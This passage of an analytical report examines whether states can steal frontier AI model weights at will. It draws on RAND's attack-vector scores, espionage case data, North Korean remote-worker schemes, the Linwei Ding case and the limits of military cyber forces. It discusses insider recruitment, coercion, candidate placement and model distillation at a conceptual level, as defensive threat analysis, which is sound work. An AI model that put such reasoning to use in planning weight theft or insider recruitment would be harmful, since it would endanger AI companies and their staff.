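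The attackers found a partial substitute for the insider. They released later versions of the worm through outside firms whose computers might connect it to the plant. This fits the idea that a state can replace a missing employee with a technical route. But these versions spread far more widely, which led to the worm's discovery, so the attackers lost the secrecy that the insider's access had given them.

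A single success also doesn't show how often such operations fail. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some of those may have been successes as impressive as Stuxnet, and others may have failed as the first front company did. Estimating a state's chance of placing an insider would require knowing how many times states had tried.

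Sabotaging centrifuges is also not much like stealing model weights. Slayton argues that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information networks. Stealing weights may require less specialised knowledge than Stuxnet did, because the thief doesn't need to learn how a centrifuge breaks. But the thief has to get a very large file out, rather than bring a small program in as the attackers at Natanz did. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes and that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

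The long preparation would also have a different effect at an AI company, because the model a state wants today may be out of date by the time its recruit gets access, whereas a plant like Natanz stays where it is for years. A state that knows only that it will want some future model can start recruiting now and have its insider take the newest one available later. But a state that decides to act only after a particular model appears has to rely on the people and tools it already has in place.

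## What RAND's expert scores show

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or kinds of action that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights. For each vector, it scores five categories of attacker on what they could do within a single operation. No score falls from one category to the next one up, as we would expect if attackers with more resources can do whatever those with fewer can. This supports the ranking less than it seems to, partly because each category by definition includes the capacities of those below it.

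### How RAND arrived at the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies. Only two specialized in insider threats.

The experts first estimated how feasible each vector was for each category. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held in-person workshops to discuss the scores. The published scores are rounded averages only in a loose sense, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions.

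Each score stands for a band of 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means one operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success against one target, and a score of 5 means the chance is above 80 per cent. The target is an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1, under which staff get little more than basic security training when they join. When a vector involves defeating a particular defence, RAND assumed the company had that defence. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if further steps are needed.

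The procedure may have influenced the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. A tentative score could therefore survive because few people had looked at it closely. RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a category can't carry out an attack that its members have carried out several times. This rule is sensible, but it probably raised more scores than it lowered, because a lack of known cases can't prove that an attack is impossible.

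RAND also needed less precise scores than the argument from state resources requires. To decide which security level should include a defence against a vector, it looked for the lowest category with a score above 1. The difference between a 4 and a 5 had no effect on that decision, but it matters a great deal for judging whether states can use a vector at will.

### Where the categories differ and where they tie

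The table shows how many of the 38 vectors received each score.

| Score | Chance of success | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 4 | 60–80% | 0 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 40–60% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 20–40% | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | Up to 20% | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The higher categories clearly do better overall, but even OC5 has more than an 80 per cent chance of success on only 20 of the 38 vectors. On the other 18, a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states has a substantial chance of failing against a weakly protected company.

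OC4 scores higher than OC3 on 24 vectors and ties with it on 14. Two of these ties are at 5, the top of the scale, so they can't show a difference. On the other 12, which include bribery, extortion and direct physical access to sensitive systems, OC4's tenfold advantage in staff and budget wasn't enough to raise the score. OC4 and OC5 also tie on 14 vectors, but nine of those are at 5, so these ties mostly show that OC4 already does very well against such an easy target.

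Some tiers get the same score because RAND's estimates include the chance that the target has the weakness in question. For example, OC3, OC4 and OC5 all score 3 for exploiting errors in how a company has configured its systems or applied its security policies. An attacker with more money can search harder for such errors, but will find them only if the company has made them.

The clearest evidence for the power of large states comes from nine vectors on which OC3 scores 1 and OC5 scores higher. They include armed break-ins, getting past physical access controls, and placing a candidate in a job at the company. RAND counts eight in its text, which is correct only if military takeover is excluded. On that vector, OC4 also scores 1 and OC5 scores 2.

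These counts depend on how finely RAND divided the vectors, so they don't measure danger. RAND counts social engineering (tricking employees into helping an attacker) as one vector and attacks through suppliers as three. A company also gains little from being safe on 20 vectors if an attacker can rely on the twenty-first.

### The scores for recruiting insiders

Five of the vectors fall under human intelligence, which works through people instead of machines. In candidate placement, the attacker trains one of its own people and gets them hired at the company. Organisational leverage means putting pressure on the company itself, for example through an investment.

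| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing help from an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placement of a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by the organisation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If "at will" means getting an insider at the chosen company before the operation ends, RAND's scores support the claim fairly well for OC5, which has more than an 80 per cent chance of success by each of the five routes. The scores don't support it for OC4, which has a 60 to 80 per cent chance with bribery or extortion, the same band as OC3, and only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of placing a candidate.

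A defender of the argument could reply that an OC4 team can try several routes. If the outcomes were independent and the team had the resources to pursue bribery, extortion and placement at full strength, all three would fail at most about 10 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), leaving at least a 90 per cent chance of recruiting or placing somebody. But the same calculation gives OC3 at least an 84 per cent chance, so it would show that crime syndicates can also get insiders more or less at will.

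The independence assumption is also doubtful, because loyal, well-paid and watchful staff would make both bribery and extortion fail. If every harder route failed whenever the easiest one did, trying several would be no better than trying the easiest alone, and both OC3 and OC4 would stay at 60 to 80 per cent. On either assumption, OC4 gains little over OC3 unless it needs its own person inside the company.

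Placement seems to depend more on preparation than bribery does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe placement as costly but highly effective, and note that attackers who use it at scale can draw on agents they trained long before choosing the target. Longer preparation time in the higher categories may explain why the placement score rises from 1 to 3 to 5 across the top three categories, while the bribery score stays the same until OC5. A criminal group with a million dollars can already offer an employee a large bribe, and having a hundred staff may not make the offer much more tempting.

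RAND counts a bribe as successful if it brings the attacker usefully closer to its goal, so even a score of 5 doesn't show that an OC5 team can recruit someone who can copy the weights. An employee with access to a helpful internal system might be enough. The scores also assume an average company at SL1. A company that already screens its staff and restricts access to its weights would presumably be harder to penetrate, and RAND published no scores for attacks on such a company.

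### How far the scores support the ranking

RAND defined the categories cumulatively before the experts scored them, so a lower score for a higher category would have nearly contradicted the definition. The absence of such scores is therefore weak evidence that more powerful attackers can do everything weaker ones can. The ties and large jumps between categories are more informative than the order, because the definition doesn't determine the size of the gaps.

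Each score describes the member of a category most capable of that attack. In OC3, this may be a crime syndicate for one vector and a disgruntled employee for the next, so the OC3 scores describe a composite attacker that is stronger than any real one. OC4 matches or beats this composite on every vector, which supports ranking it above OC3. But the OC4 scores also describe the best operations in the category, and a less capable OC4 team might well do worse than the best crime syndicate.

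The scores also seem to leave out the insider's main advantage, which is the access they already have. OC3 includes insiders, so it should score 5 on any vector that would measure the ability to use files the attacker is authorised to read. But its only two 5s are for social engineering and for expanding illegitimately obtained access. The table therefore can't show whether a hundred-person state team can match a senior researcher who already has permission to read the weights.

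RAND's scores also combine ability with willingness. RAND asked whether an attacker could carry out an attack and would do so if stealing the weights required it. The most powerful states have plenty of soldiers, but OC5 scores only 2 for military takeover, presumably because a state would be reluctant to send them. Similarly, the tie between OC3 and OC4 on bribery might mean that a state agency is better than a crime syndicate at recruiting people but more worried about being caught. It could just as well mean that the two are alike in both respects.

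The bands can also hide a reversal. If a crime syndicate had a 78 per cent chance of success with bribery and a state team had a 62 per cent chance, both would score 4. If a theft required three independent steps at these odds, the difference would grow, with the syndicate succeeding about 47 per cent of the time and the state team about 24 per cent. A hidden advantage for the state would grow in the same way. RAND acknowledges that its scores also leave out the ability to combine vectors creatively, which may be one of a state's greatest strengths.

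RAND's experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3, yet the argument from state resources depends most on reliable scores for those two higher tiers. Their opinions varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains and unusual ways of reaching data or networks, but little on purely digital attacks. The six vectors whose scores rise by two whole points from OC4 to OC5 all belong to these disputed groups. Three of them, including candidate placement, are in human intelligence.

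However, a score of 5 leaves less room for disagreement than a score of 3. If the scores were ordinary rounded averages, a 5 would need an average of at least 4.5, so at least half the experts must have given a 5. A 3 could come from experts who all agreed on 3, or from a group split evenly between 1 and 5. OC5's 5 for candidate placement would then be stronger evidence of agreement than OC4's 3. Since RAND's averages were only approximate, this justifies somewhat more confidence in OC5's high scores but doesn't prove that the experts agreed on them.

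The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later found that some people from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical defences were necessary or worth their cost, while most people from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. A panel with more former spies might have given OC4 and OC5 higher scores for physical attacks and recruitment, either because former spies know of operations that never became public or because they tend to notice the threats they were trained to handle.

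Some scores may also be out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI. One of these is distillation, where RAND gave OC3 and OC4 a 2 and OC5 a 3. Those scores now look too low if the US agencies were right in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation on a large scale.

The scores would test the ranking better if experts rated an insider, a crime syndicate and a state team individually against a company with strong security, and scored ability and willingness separately. Strong security might change the order as well as the scores, because measures that keep outsiders away from the weights do less against insiders who need access for their work.

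### Why research know-how gives a different result

For RAND's 2026 study of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts rated human-intelligence threats (attacks through people) as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. In the 2024 scores, by contrast, OC1 and OC2 had at most a 20 per cent chance of success with any human-intelligence vector.

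Much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker is trying to steal. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, so an attacker who recruits an employee still has to get a very large file out. RAND also pointed out in 2024 that most work with the weights doesn't require reading them freely. So a company can make its staff use software that lets them run a model without copying it.

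Know-how is much harder to confine, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Workshop participants said that even some of the field's most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism that most modern language models are built on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An attacker could learn an idea this way without a hundred colleagues or a budget of $10 million.

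Brass-Gershovich and colleagues changed the list of vectors to match, adding the risk from former employees, who take what they learned to their next job, and elicitation, which means drawing out information through seemingly innocent conversation. They explain that the attacks open to everyone, including amateurs, succeed mainly because of human and procedural failures by the defender. For example, any attacker can use what an employee reveals by talking too freely.

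Resources still matter for some ways of stealing know-how. The participants thought tampering with a company's hardware before delivery was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary physical access and relationships with manufacturers. A state can also send people to many conferences and keep up a friendship with a researcher for years, so it should be more likely than an amateur to hear something valuable, even if both have a good chance.

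The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable, though. In 2026 the participants rated each vector on a binary scale, and the researchers converted the combined answers to five points. A high score may therefore mean that most participants thought an attack was feasible, not that they gave it an 80 per cent chance of success. The human-intelligence group also contains different vectors in the two reports, and the high ratings for amateurs may come mostly from careless talk and former employees, with little change in the ratings for bribery. Readers can't easily check this, because the appendix that the 2026 report cites for its full scores is about dividing information into compartments.

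Even so, the idea that the asset matters has support beyond these ratings. RAND had already observed in 2024 that a model's architecture is easier to steal than its weights, because it is small enough for a departing engineer to remember and because many more people need to know it.

Resources matter again once the know-how has been stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use stolen weights without training anything, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone who has the data, engineers and computing power to train a model with it. An amateur who learns such a method from a talkative researcher probably can't use it, but might be able to sell it to a company or state that can.

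## Whether states can acquire insiders at will

RAND's experts thought that a top-priority state operation would very probably get an insider at a weakly protected company. Public espionage cases offer a rough check on that estimate if "at will" is clearly defined. A state can acquire insiders at will if it can get a chosen kind of access, at a chosen target, by a chosen date. A state that wants one company's newest weights by June fails this test if it recruits an accountant there, a researcher at a rival company, or the right person two years late. An intelligence service may therefore recruit many insiders and still fail the test because it took whoever was available.

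### Four routes to an insider

A state can recruit an employee, coerce one, place its own candidate in a job, or accept a volunteer. Intelligence services don't publish how long these take, so the times below are rough judgements.

| Route | What money buys | Time needed | What the state can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting an employee | Payments, and staff to find and befriend likely candidates | Months or years to win someone's trust | Whether anyone with the right access will agree |
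| Coercing an employee | Research into people's debts, affairs and families | Little if the state already has damaging material | Whether such material exists, and whether the victim reports the threat |
| Placing a candidate | Training, false identities and local helpers | Weeks for an ordinary job, perhaps years for a trusted one | Whether the company hires the candidate, and what access it grants |
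| Accepting a volunteer | Rewards, and staff to receive offers | Very little once the volunteer appears | Who volunteers, where and when |

Money and technical skill help most in finding people to approach. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that state-linked hackers have collected the data needed for this by stealing the security clearance files of more than 20 million US federal employees, the health records of nearly 80 million people and the financial histories of some 145 million. Combining such records could show who works on something sensitive and is also in debt. The piece was written by people building a secure communications product, who have an interest in stressing the danger. Still, an intelligence service with these records would clearly have a better starting point than a criminal group without them, though it wouldn't know who would accept an offer.

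The same records could help a state coerce employees. Doyle (2025) quotes a scholar who describes foreign services targeting people who have become romantically involved with an agent, or whom they have manoeuvred into a compromising position. A state may also have power over an employee's relatives if they live on its territory, which a criminal group abroad could not easily match. But a coerced employee has a reason to confess to the employer, since confessing can sometimes end the pressure.

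When a state tries to place an agent in a company, the company controls much of the timetable. It decides when to advertise a job, whom to hire and when to trust a new employee with anything valuable. Dutch intelligence reportedly needed about three years to get its agent into Natanz, even though it had set up the front companies itself.

Volunteers can be extremely valuable. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who worked with secret codes, offered his services to the Soviet Union and spied for it for about 20 years. The Soviet Union quickly gained excellent access, but it hadn't chosen Walker and couldn't have found another volunteer like him whenever it needed one.

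### Americans who spied

The fullest public data on how insiders begin comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 American citizens in PERSEREC's database who committed espionage or related offences. It divides them into three groups by when they began, and records whether they volunteered or were recruited for 207 of them. The last column adds up Herbig's three groups.

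| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) | 120 (58%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) | 57 (28%) |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) | 30 (14%) |

Foreign services recruited only 57 of these people in 69 years, fewer than one a year for all services combined. More than twice as many volunteered. If states could get the insiders they wanted at will, one might expect them to depend less on volunteers.

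However, many of the volunteers counted never became agents of a foreign state. Jeffrey Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer, tried to sell documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes for $100,000, but the buyers were undercover FBI agents. Brian Orr, who had worked on the network that controls US military satellites, sold data to an undercover agent for $5,000. Of those who began after 1989, the authorities intercepted 28 per cent before they passed anything on. Some of the others leaked secrets to the public without intending to help a foreign service.

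Money also mattered less than one might expect from the argument about state resources. It was a motive for 45 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s but only 28 per cent of those who began later, when divided loyalties were the second most common motive at 22 per cent. Of the later group, 68 per cent received no payment, partly because the authorities stopped many of them in time. Many of the people in Herbig's data would have spied, or tried to, without the better offers that a service with a larger budget can make.

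These people mostly took government secrets, and employees of AI companies may respond differently to money or pressure. But the two groups have become more alike. About 44 per cent of those who began spying after 1989 held no current security clearance, and Herbig describes economic espionage as a growing threat.

### The cases nobody caught

All these figures come from known cases. PERSEREC's database includes people who defected, died or made a deal before trial, if there was clear evidence of espionage, but it can't include undiscovered spies. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more spies than those listed, and that the authorities have kept some discovered cases secret. History News Network quotes a 2002 PERSEREC report that noted additional cases in classified government records.

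The authorities probably don't catch volunteers and recruits equally often, so missing cases could distort the comparison between them. The FBI watches the embassies that volunteers are likely to visit, and its agents pose as foreign buyers. A recruit has a trained foreign officer who can choose safer ways to meet. If the authorities caught 60 per cent of volunteers and 20 per cent of recruits (both figures are invented), the 120 known volunteers would imply a total of 200, and the 57 known recruits a total of 285. Recruits would then outnumber volunteers, although fewer of them are known.

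The data also omit people who refused recruitment. A foreign service that recruited 57 Americans after 100 approaches would be formidable, while one that needed 10,000 approaches would be relying on luck. Nobody outside the services knows how many approaches they made, so a company can't use the share of spies who were recruits to estimate how likely its own staff are to agree.

People whom a foreign service placed in a job are also largely missing, so evidence about placement has to come from elsewhere. Taylor and Snow (2010), who compiled a similar set of American traitors, left out foreign agents sent to penetrate national security organisations unless they had become US citizens and been caught. Herbig's sample also consists of citizens.

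### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has placed many IT workers in American companies by having them apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities. Helpers in the United States receive the employers' laptops and keep them running there, so that the workers appear to be in the country. In a statement published by the Justice Department, the FBI said that North Korea had trained and deployed thousands of such workers.

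Prosecutors have given figures for particular schemes or groups of defendants. The first row below comes from Axios' *The Justice Department indicts two Americans in North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025), the second from a Justice Department announcement of guilty pleas, and the third from the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

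| Announced | US companies affected | Revenue | Stolen or compromised identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | At least 64 | At least $866,255 from ten of them | Not given |
| November 2025 | More than 136 | More than $2.2 million | More than 18 |
| April 2026 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least 80 |

Adding up the rows wouldn't give a reliable total, because the same company may have been a victim more than once and other schemes are missing. An FBI official quoted by Fox News put the whole effort's revenue at "hundreds of millions of dollars" but didn't explain how the FBI reached that figure.

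These schemes are good evidence that a state can place people in ordinary jobs cheaply and repeatedly. They also suggest that a state need not be among the richest to do this, since the Defense Science Board did not include North Korea among the countries it said could afford its top tiers.

But North Korea's workers mostly seem to have wanted wages. According to an indictment described by SecurityWeek, they had to earn at least $10,000 a month, and their employers held "socialism competitions" to reward those who brought in the most. A worker with that quota can take a job at any company that makes an offer, so the schemes didn't have to meet any of the three conditions for acquiring an insider at will.

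Many of the jobs may also have been short. Revenue in the April 2026 case averages about $50,000 per company, which one worker on the minimum quota would earn in five months. The November 2025 figures average about $16,000 per company, or less than two months' quota. Prosecutors may have traced only part of the money, so these averages are a weak guide to how long the jobs lasted. A worker who leaves after a few months has little time to earn a company's trust.

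Getting hired is also much easier than getting a job that gives access to the weights. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, of whom 50 can copy the weights. If a state could place workers there at random, each would have a 1 per cent chance of getting one of those 50 jobs. A hundred placements would give the state a 63 per cent chance of filling at least one. The real odds are probably worse, because a company is unlikely to give such a job to a new remote worker whom nobody has met. North Korea's schemes also spread their workers across many companies, while a state that wanted one company's weights would have to get impostors past the same recruiters repeatedly.

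A state can still benefit from placing a worker in an ordinary job. The Justice Department says that North Korean workers have taken proprietary and sensitive data from employers and used stolen data for extortion. A placed worker could also give a state's hackers a starting point inside an AI company's network, from which they might work towards the weights. The hackers would still need a technical attack, but a shorter one, and the company could reduce the danger by isolating ordinary staff accounts from the servers that hold the weights.

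### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 without needing anyone to place him there. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, and he promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on an adapted copy of Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

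The stolen pages described the specialised chips and networking hardware Google uses to train and run large models, and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. The case therefore involves an AI developer but isn't an example of weight theft.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the espionage counts and upheld the others. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria saw no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government. He thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the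 Chinese government".

Ding applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai in late 2023, and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, concerned what he knew or intended earlier, between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was uploading the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which hardly describes a well-run state operation.

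Even the jury's original verdict wouldn't have proved that China recruited or directed Ding. In an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria explained that the economic espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The prosecution had to prove Ding's state of mind, which it could in principle have done without showing that any official had ever spoken to him.

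On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that it accused of financing the company. MiraclePlus, a venture firm set up by a former Microsoft executive, denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Even if MiraclePlus did finance the company, such private backing would not amount to recruitment by a state.

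Ding's theft is therefore not a confirmed case of a state recruiting an insider at an AI developer. An FBI official had called the January verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, so no earlier conviction on such charges can provide a confirmed case either.

The lack of a conviction is only weak evidence that states haven't tried, because a state's role is hard to prove in court. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how prosecutors spent years trying to bring China's state-owned Pangang Group to trial. The court repeatedly rejected their attempts even to serve the company with a summons, and the Justice Department eventually dropped the case.

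Prosecutors have had more success in winning convictions in other industries. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) reports that a jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, of conspiring to commit economic espionage involving turbine designs, although it acquitted him on four other counts and couldn't agree on seven. In November 2022 a court sentenced Yanjun Xu, the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, to 20 years for economic espionage. An AI company would be unwise to assume that an intelligence service willing to pursue industrial secrets has no interest in the company's secrets.

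Zheng belonged to the Thousand Talents Program, another Chinese scheme for attracting expertise. Such programs suggest how a state could benefit from insiders without recruiting them individually. The state advertises money for useful knowledge, and some applicants may bring their employers' secrets. A larger budget should attract more applicants, but the state gives up most of its control over whom it gets and when.

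### When one success is enough

A defender of the argument from state resources can accept much of this and reply that a state needs to recruit only one insider. Even if most employees are loyal, an intelligence service that can approach many of them will eventually find one who isn't.

The reply works best for secrets that many people can reach. At Ding's trial, the defence argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The defence had reason to stress this number because it wanted to show that Google had failed to protect its secrets. But if the number was even roughly right, a state that wanted those documents had a great many people it could approach. A company can give far fewer people access to its weights, which can be kept on secured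 central servers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

With few people to approach, failures become more costly, because someone who refuses may also report the approach. Suppose that each person approached agrees with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. The state approaches *N* people one after another, and the first report leads the company to close off the route. The chance of success is then

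*a*/(*a* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *r*)^*N*].

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person agrees or reports, and the fraction is the chance that the first person to do so agrees rather than reports. The table gives results for some invented probabilities.

| How employees respond | 10 people with access | 100 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 5% agree, and nobody reports | 40% | 99% |
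| 5% agree, 20% report | 19% | 20% |
| 20% agree, 5% report | 75% | 80% |

If no employee reports being approached, the defender is right that persistence works, and a hundred approaches make success almost certain. If a fifth of employees would report an approach, the state's chance of success can't rise above 20 per cent however many people it approaches. Contacting everybody at once doesn't avoid the problem, because with ten people there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one report, and the new insider would have to copy the weights before the company reacted.

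A skilled service can improve its odds by choosing people carefully and hiding its purpose until it has a good idea of how they will respond. The last row might describe such a service. Its chance with ten people is far better than a clumsy service's with a hundred, so a state's skill at recruitment may matter more than the number of approaches it makes. But this care takes time, and if the service could get to know only four people before its deadline, its chance would fall from 75 to about 55 per cent.

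The model understates the state's chances in one respect, because a single report won't always close the route. An employee may report only an odd conversation at a conference, and the company may relax again after a few months. A state that can wait would then get another chance, though perhaps not by its chosen date. Fear of exposure may also deter it.

A company can make the state's task harder by requiring two people to cooperate to copy the weights. The state then needs two employees to agree before anybody reports it. The skilled service's chance of recruiting both would be at most 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), and the clumsy one's at most 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2).

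## Whether money buys skill and patience

A state that can't count on getting an insider in time has to rely more on its own hackers. The argument from state resources therefore holds only if money buys skill more dependably than it buys access. Money must also buy patience, because a state gains little from starting a three-year operation if the people running it leave after two years.

### Why cyber forces are hard to build

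In his 2022 book *No Shortcuts: Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force*, the security researcher Max Smeets disputes the idea that a large budget is enough. By then, more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. But Smeets points out in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), an essay based on the book, that few people appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. He divides what a force needs into five elements.

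| Element | What it includes | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hackers, developers and testers, but also linguists, lawyers, strategists and experts on the target country | Technical staff can't do the job alone |
| Exploits | Ways of using software flaws, including flaws the vendor already knows about | One attack may need several flaws in sequence |
| Toolset | Software for breaking into a system and working inside it | Developers can't be sure what a tool will meet in the target's system |
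| Infrastructure | Servers, databases of possible targets, and simulated networks for training | Much of it has to exist before an operation starts |
| Organisation | The structure that makes these specialists work together and with other agencies | A flawless attack can still fail to achieve what the government wanted |

A weakness in one element can waste the money spent on the others. Suppose an operation succeeds only if all five elements work, and that four of them each work 95 per cent of the time but the organisation works only half the time. If these invented probabilities are independent, the operation succeeds about 41 per cent of the time. Perfecting the four strong elements would raise this to 50 per cent, while improving the organisation to 75 per cent would raise it to 61. In the earlier model of budgets and prices, an attacker can buy each attribute separately, so the model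 leaves out this effect.

Exploits are probably the easiest of the five to buy, and Smeets thinks people exaggerate the importance of zero-days. He quotes Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's hacking unit, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Vendors can take months to fix a known flaw, and customers may take longer to install the fix. If Joyce is right, a large stock of exploits gives a state less of an advantage than its price suggests.

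Smeets was writing about military commands, which often aim to disrupt or destroy something. Stealing a file requires less planning for side effects, but a state that wants one particular company's weights still has to prepare a lot. American University's review of the book, *No Shortcuts*, describes operations against a specific target as requiring custom tools and detailed knowledge of the target's systems.

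Smeets's argument mainly counts against the idea that a rich state with a weak programme can quickly buy a strong one. It doesn't imply that small attackers are as capable as states, because criminal groups also need people, tools and infrastructure, and have less money to spend on them. If a state has already built a working organisation, rivals would struggle to copy it.

### What US Cyber Command gets for its budget

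US Cyber Command runs the American military's operations in cyberspace, and its problems are unusually well documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) puts the military's 2027 budget request for cyberspace operations at $7.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. Congress's audit office, GAO (2025), counted about 61,000 military and civilian staff and more than 9,500 contractors in almost 440 organisations.

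Far fewer of these people attack foreign networks. The Cyber Mission Force, which carries out Cyber Command's operations, had about 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018, six years after the military began to build it. Some of its teams only defend American networks. The NSA has its own hackers, so the number of American attackers could exceed 6,200, but a national headcount can still be misleading.

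Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that the force he commands meets readiness standards but is "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Readiness standards may be a poor measure of skill, though. *US Cyber Force* (2024), a report that criticises how the military recruits and trains its hackers, claims that leaders have often made the statistics look better instead of fixing shortages. It cites as an example Cyber Command's 2018 certification that all 133 teams had enough properly trained people.

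Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, described a more specific shortage in *Media Call* (2026), a briefing by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute. He said he used to think the military had too few cyber staff overall, until someone from the NSA told him the total was closer to adequate. The military is short of people at the master level, the highest of three grades.

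Several obstacles keep the budget from producing more of them:

- **Hiring.** Montgomery complained that the services recruit for push-ups and running speed rather than programming. The Navy does look for technical talent, but steers its highest scorers towards nuclear power.
- **Pay.** People from different services can earn different amounts for the same work. Since 2017 Cyber Command has had legal authority to oversee incentive pay. However, Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member, said at the same briefing that the command couldn't use it because the law also requires coordination with the service chiefs.
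- **Turnover.** Slides from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, state that the military often moved cyber specialists to unrelated jobs after a single tour, so their skills declined. Many of the best left for private companies after their first tour.
- **Rivalry.** Four services supply Cyber Command's staff, and each has other priorities. The NSA also takes some of the best people. GAO warned that unnecessary overlap between organisations can mean paying for the same service twice or more.

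Montgomery favours a separate military service for cyberspace, while the Pentagon prefers to reform the current system, so both have reason to dwell on its faults. Their agreement about those faults is more credible because they support rival remedies. Even reform requires a lot of coordination. Sutton (2026), in *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton*, told senators that the Pentagon's plan has 97 tasks shared among 17 parts of the department.

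More money can help with some of this. In October 2026 the Pentagon introduced a scheme that pays cyber staff more as their skills improve. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, reports that the scheme replaced older bonuses and would have cut some people's pay by $100 to $1,000 a month, so the Pentagon let them keep the higher payment for a year. More than 21 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force had gained higher qualifications since the Pentagon announced the scheme in June. That suggests pay can raise skill within months, unless many of them already had the skill and only now had a reason to get it certified.

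Montgomery said the most common complaint in interviews with cyber staff was about how the government organises the work. Money was a factor in their decisions to leave, but this frustration was a bigger one, and higher pay would do less to address it.

### The i-Soon leak

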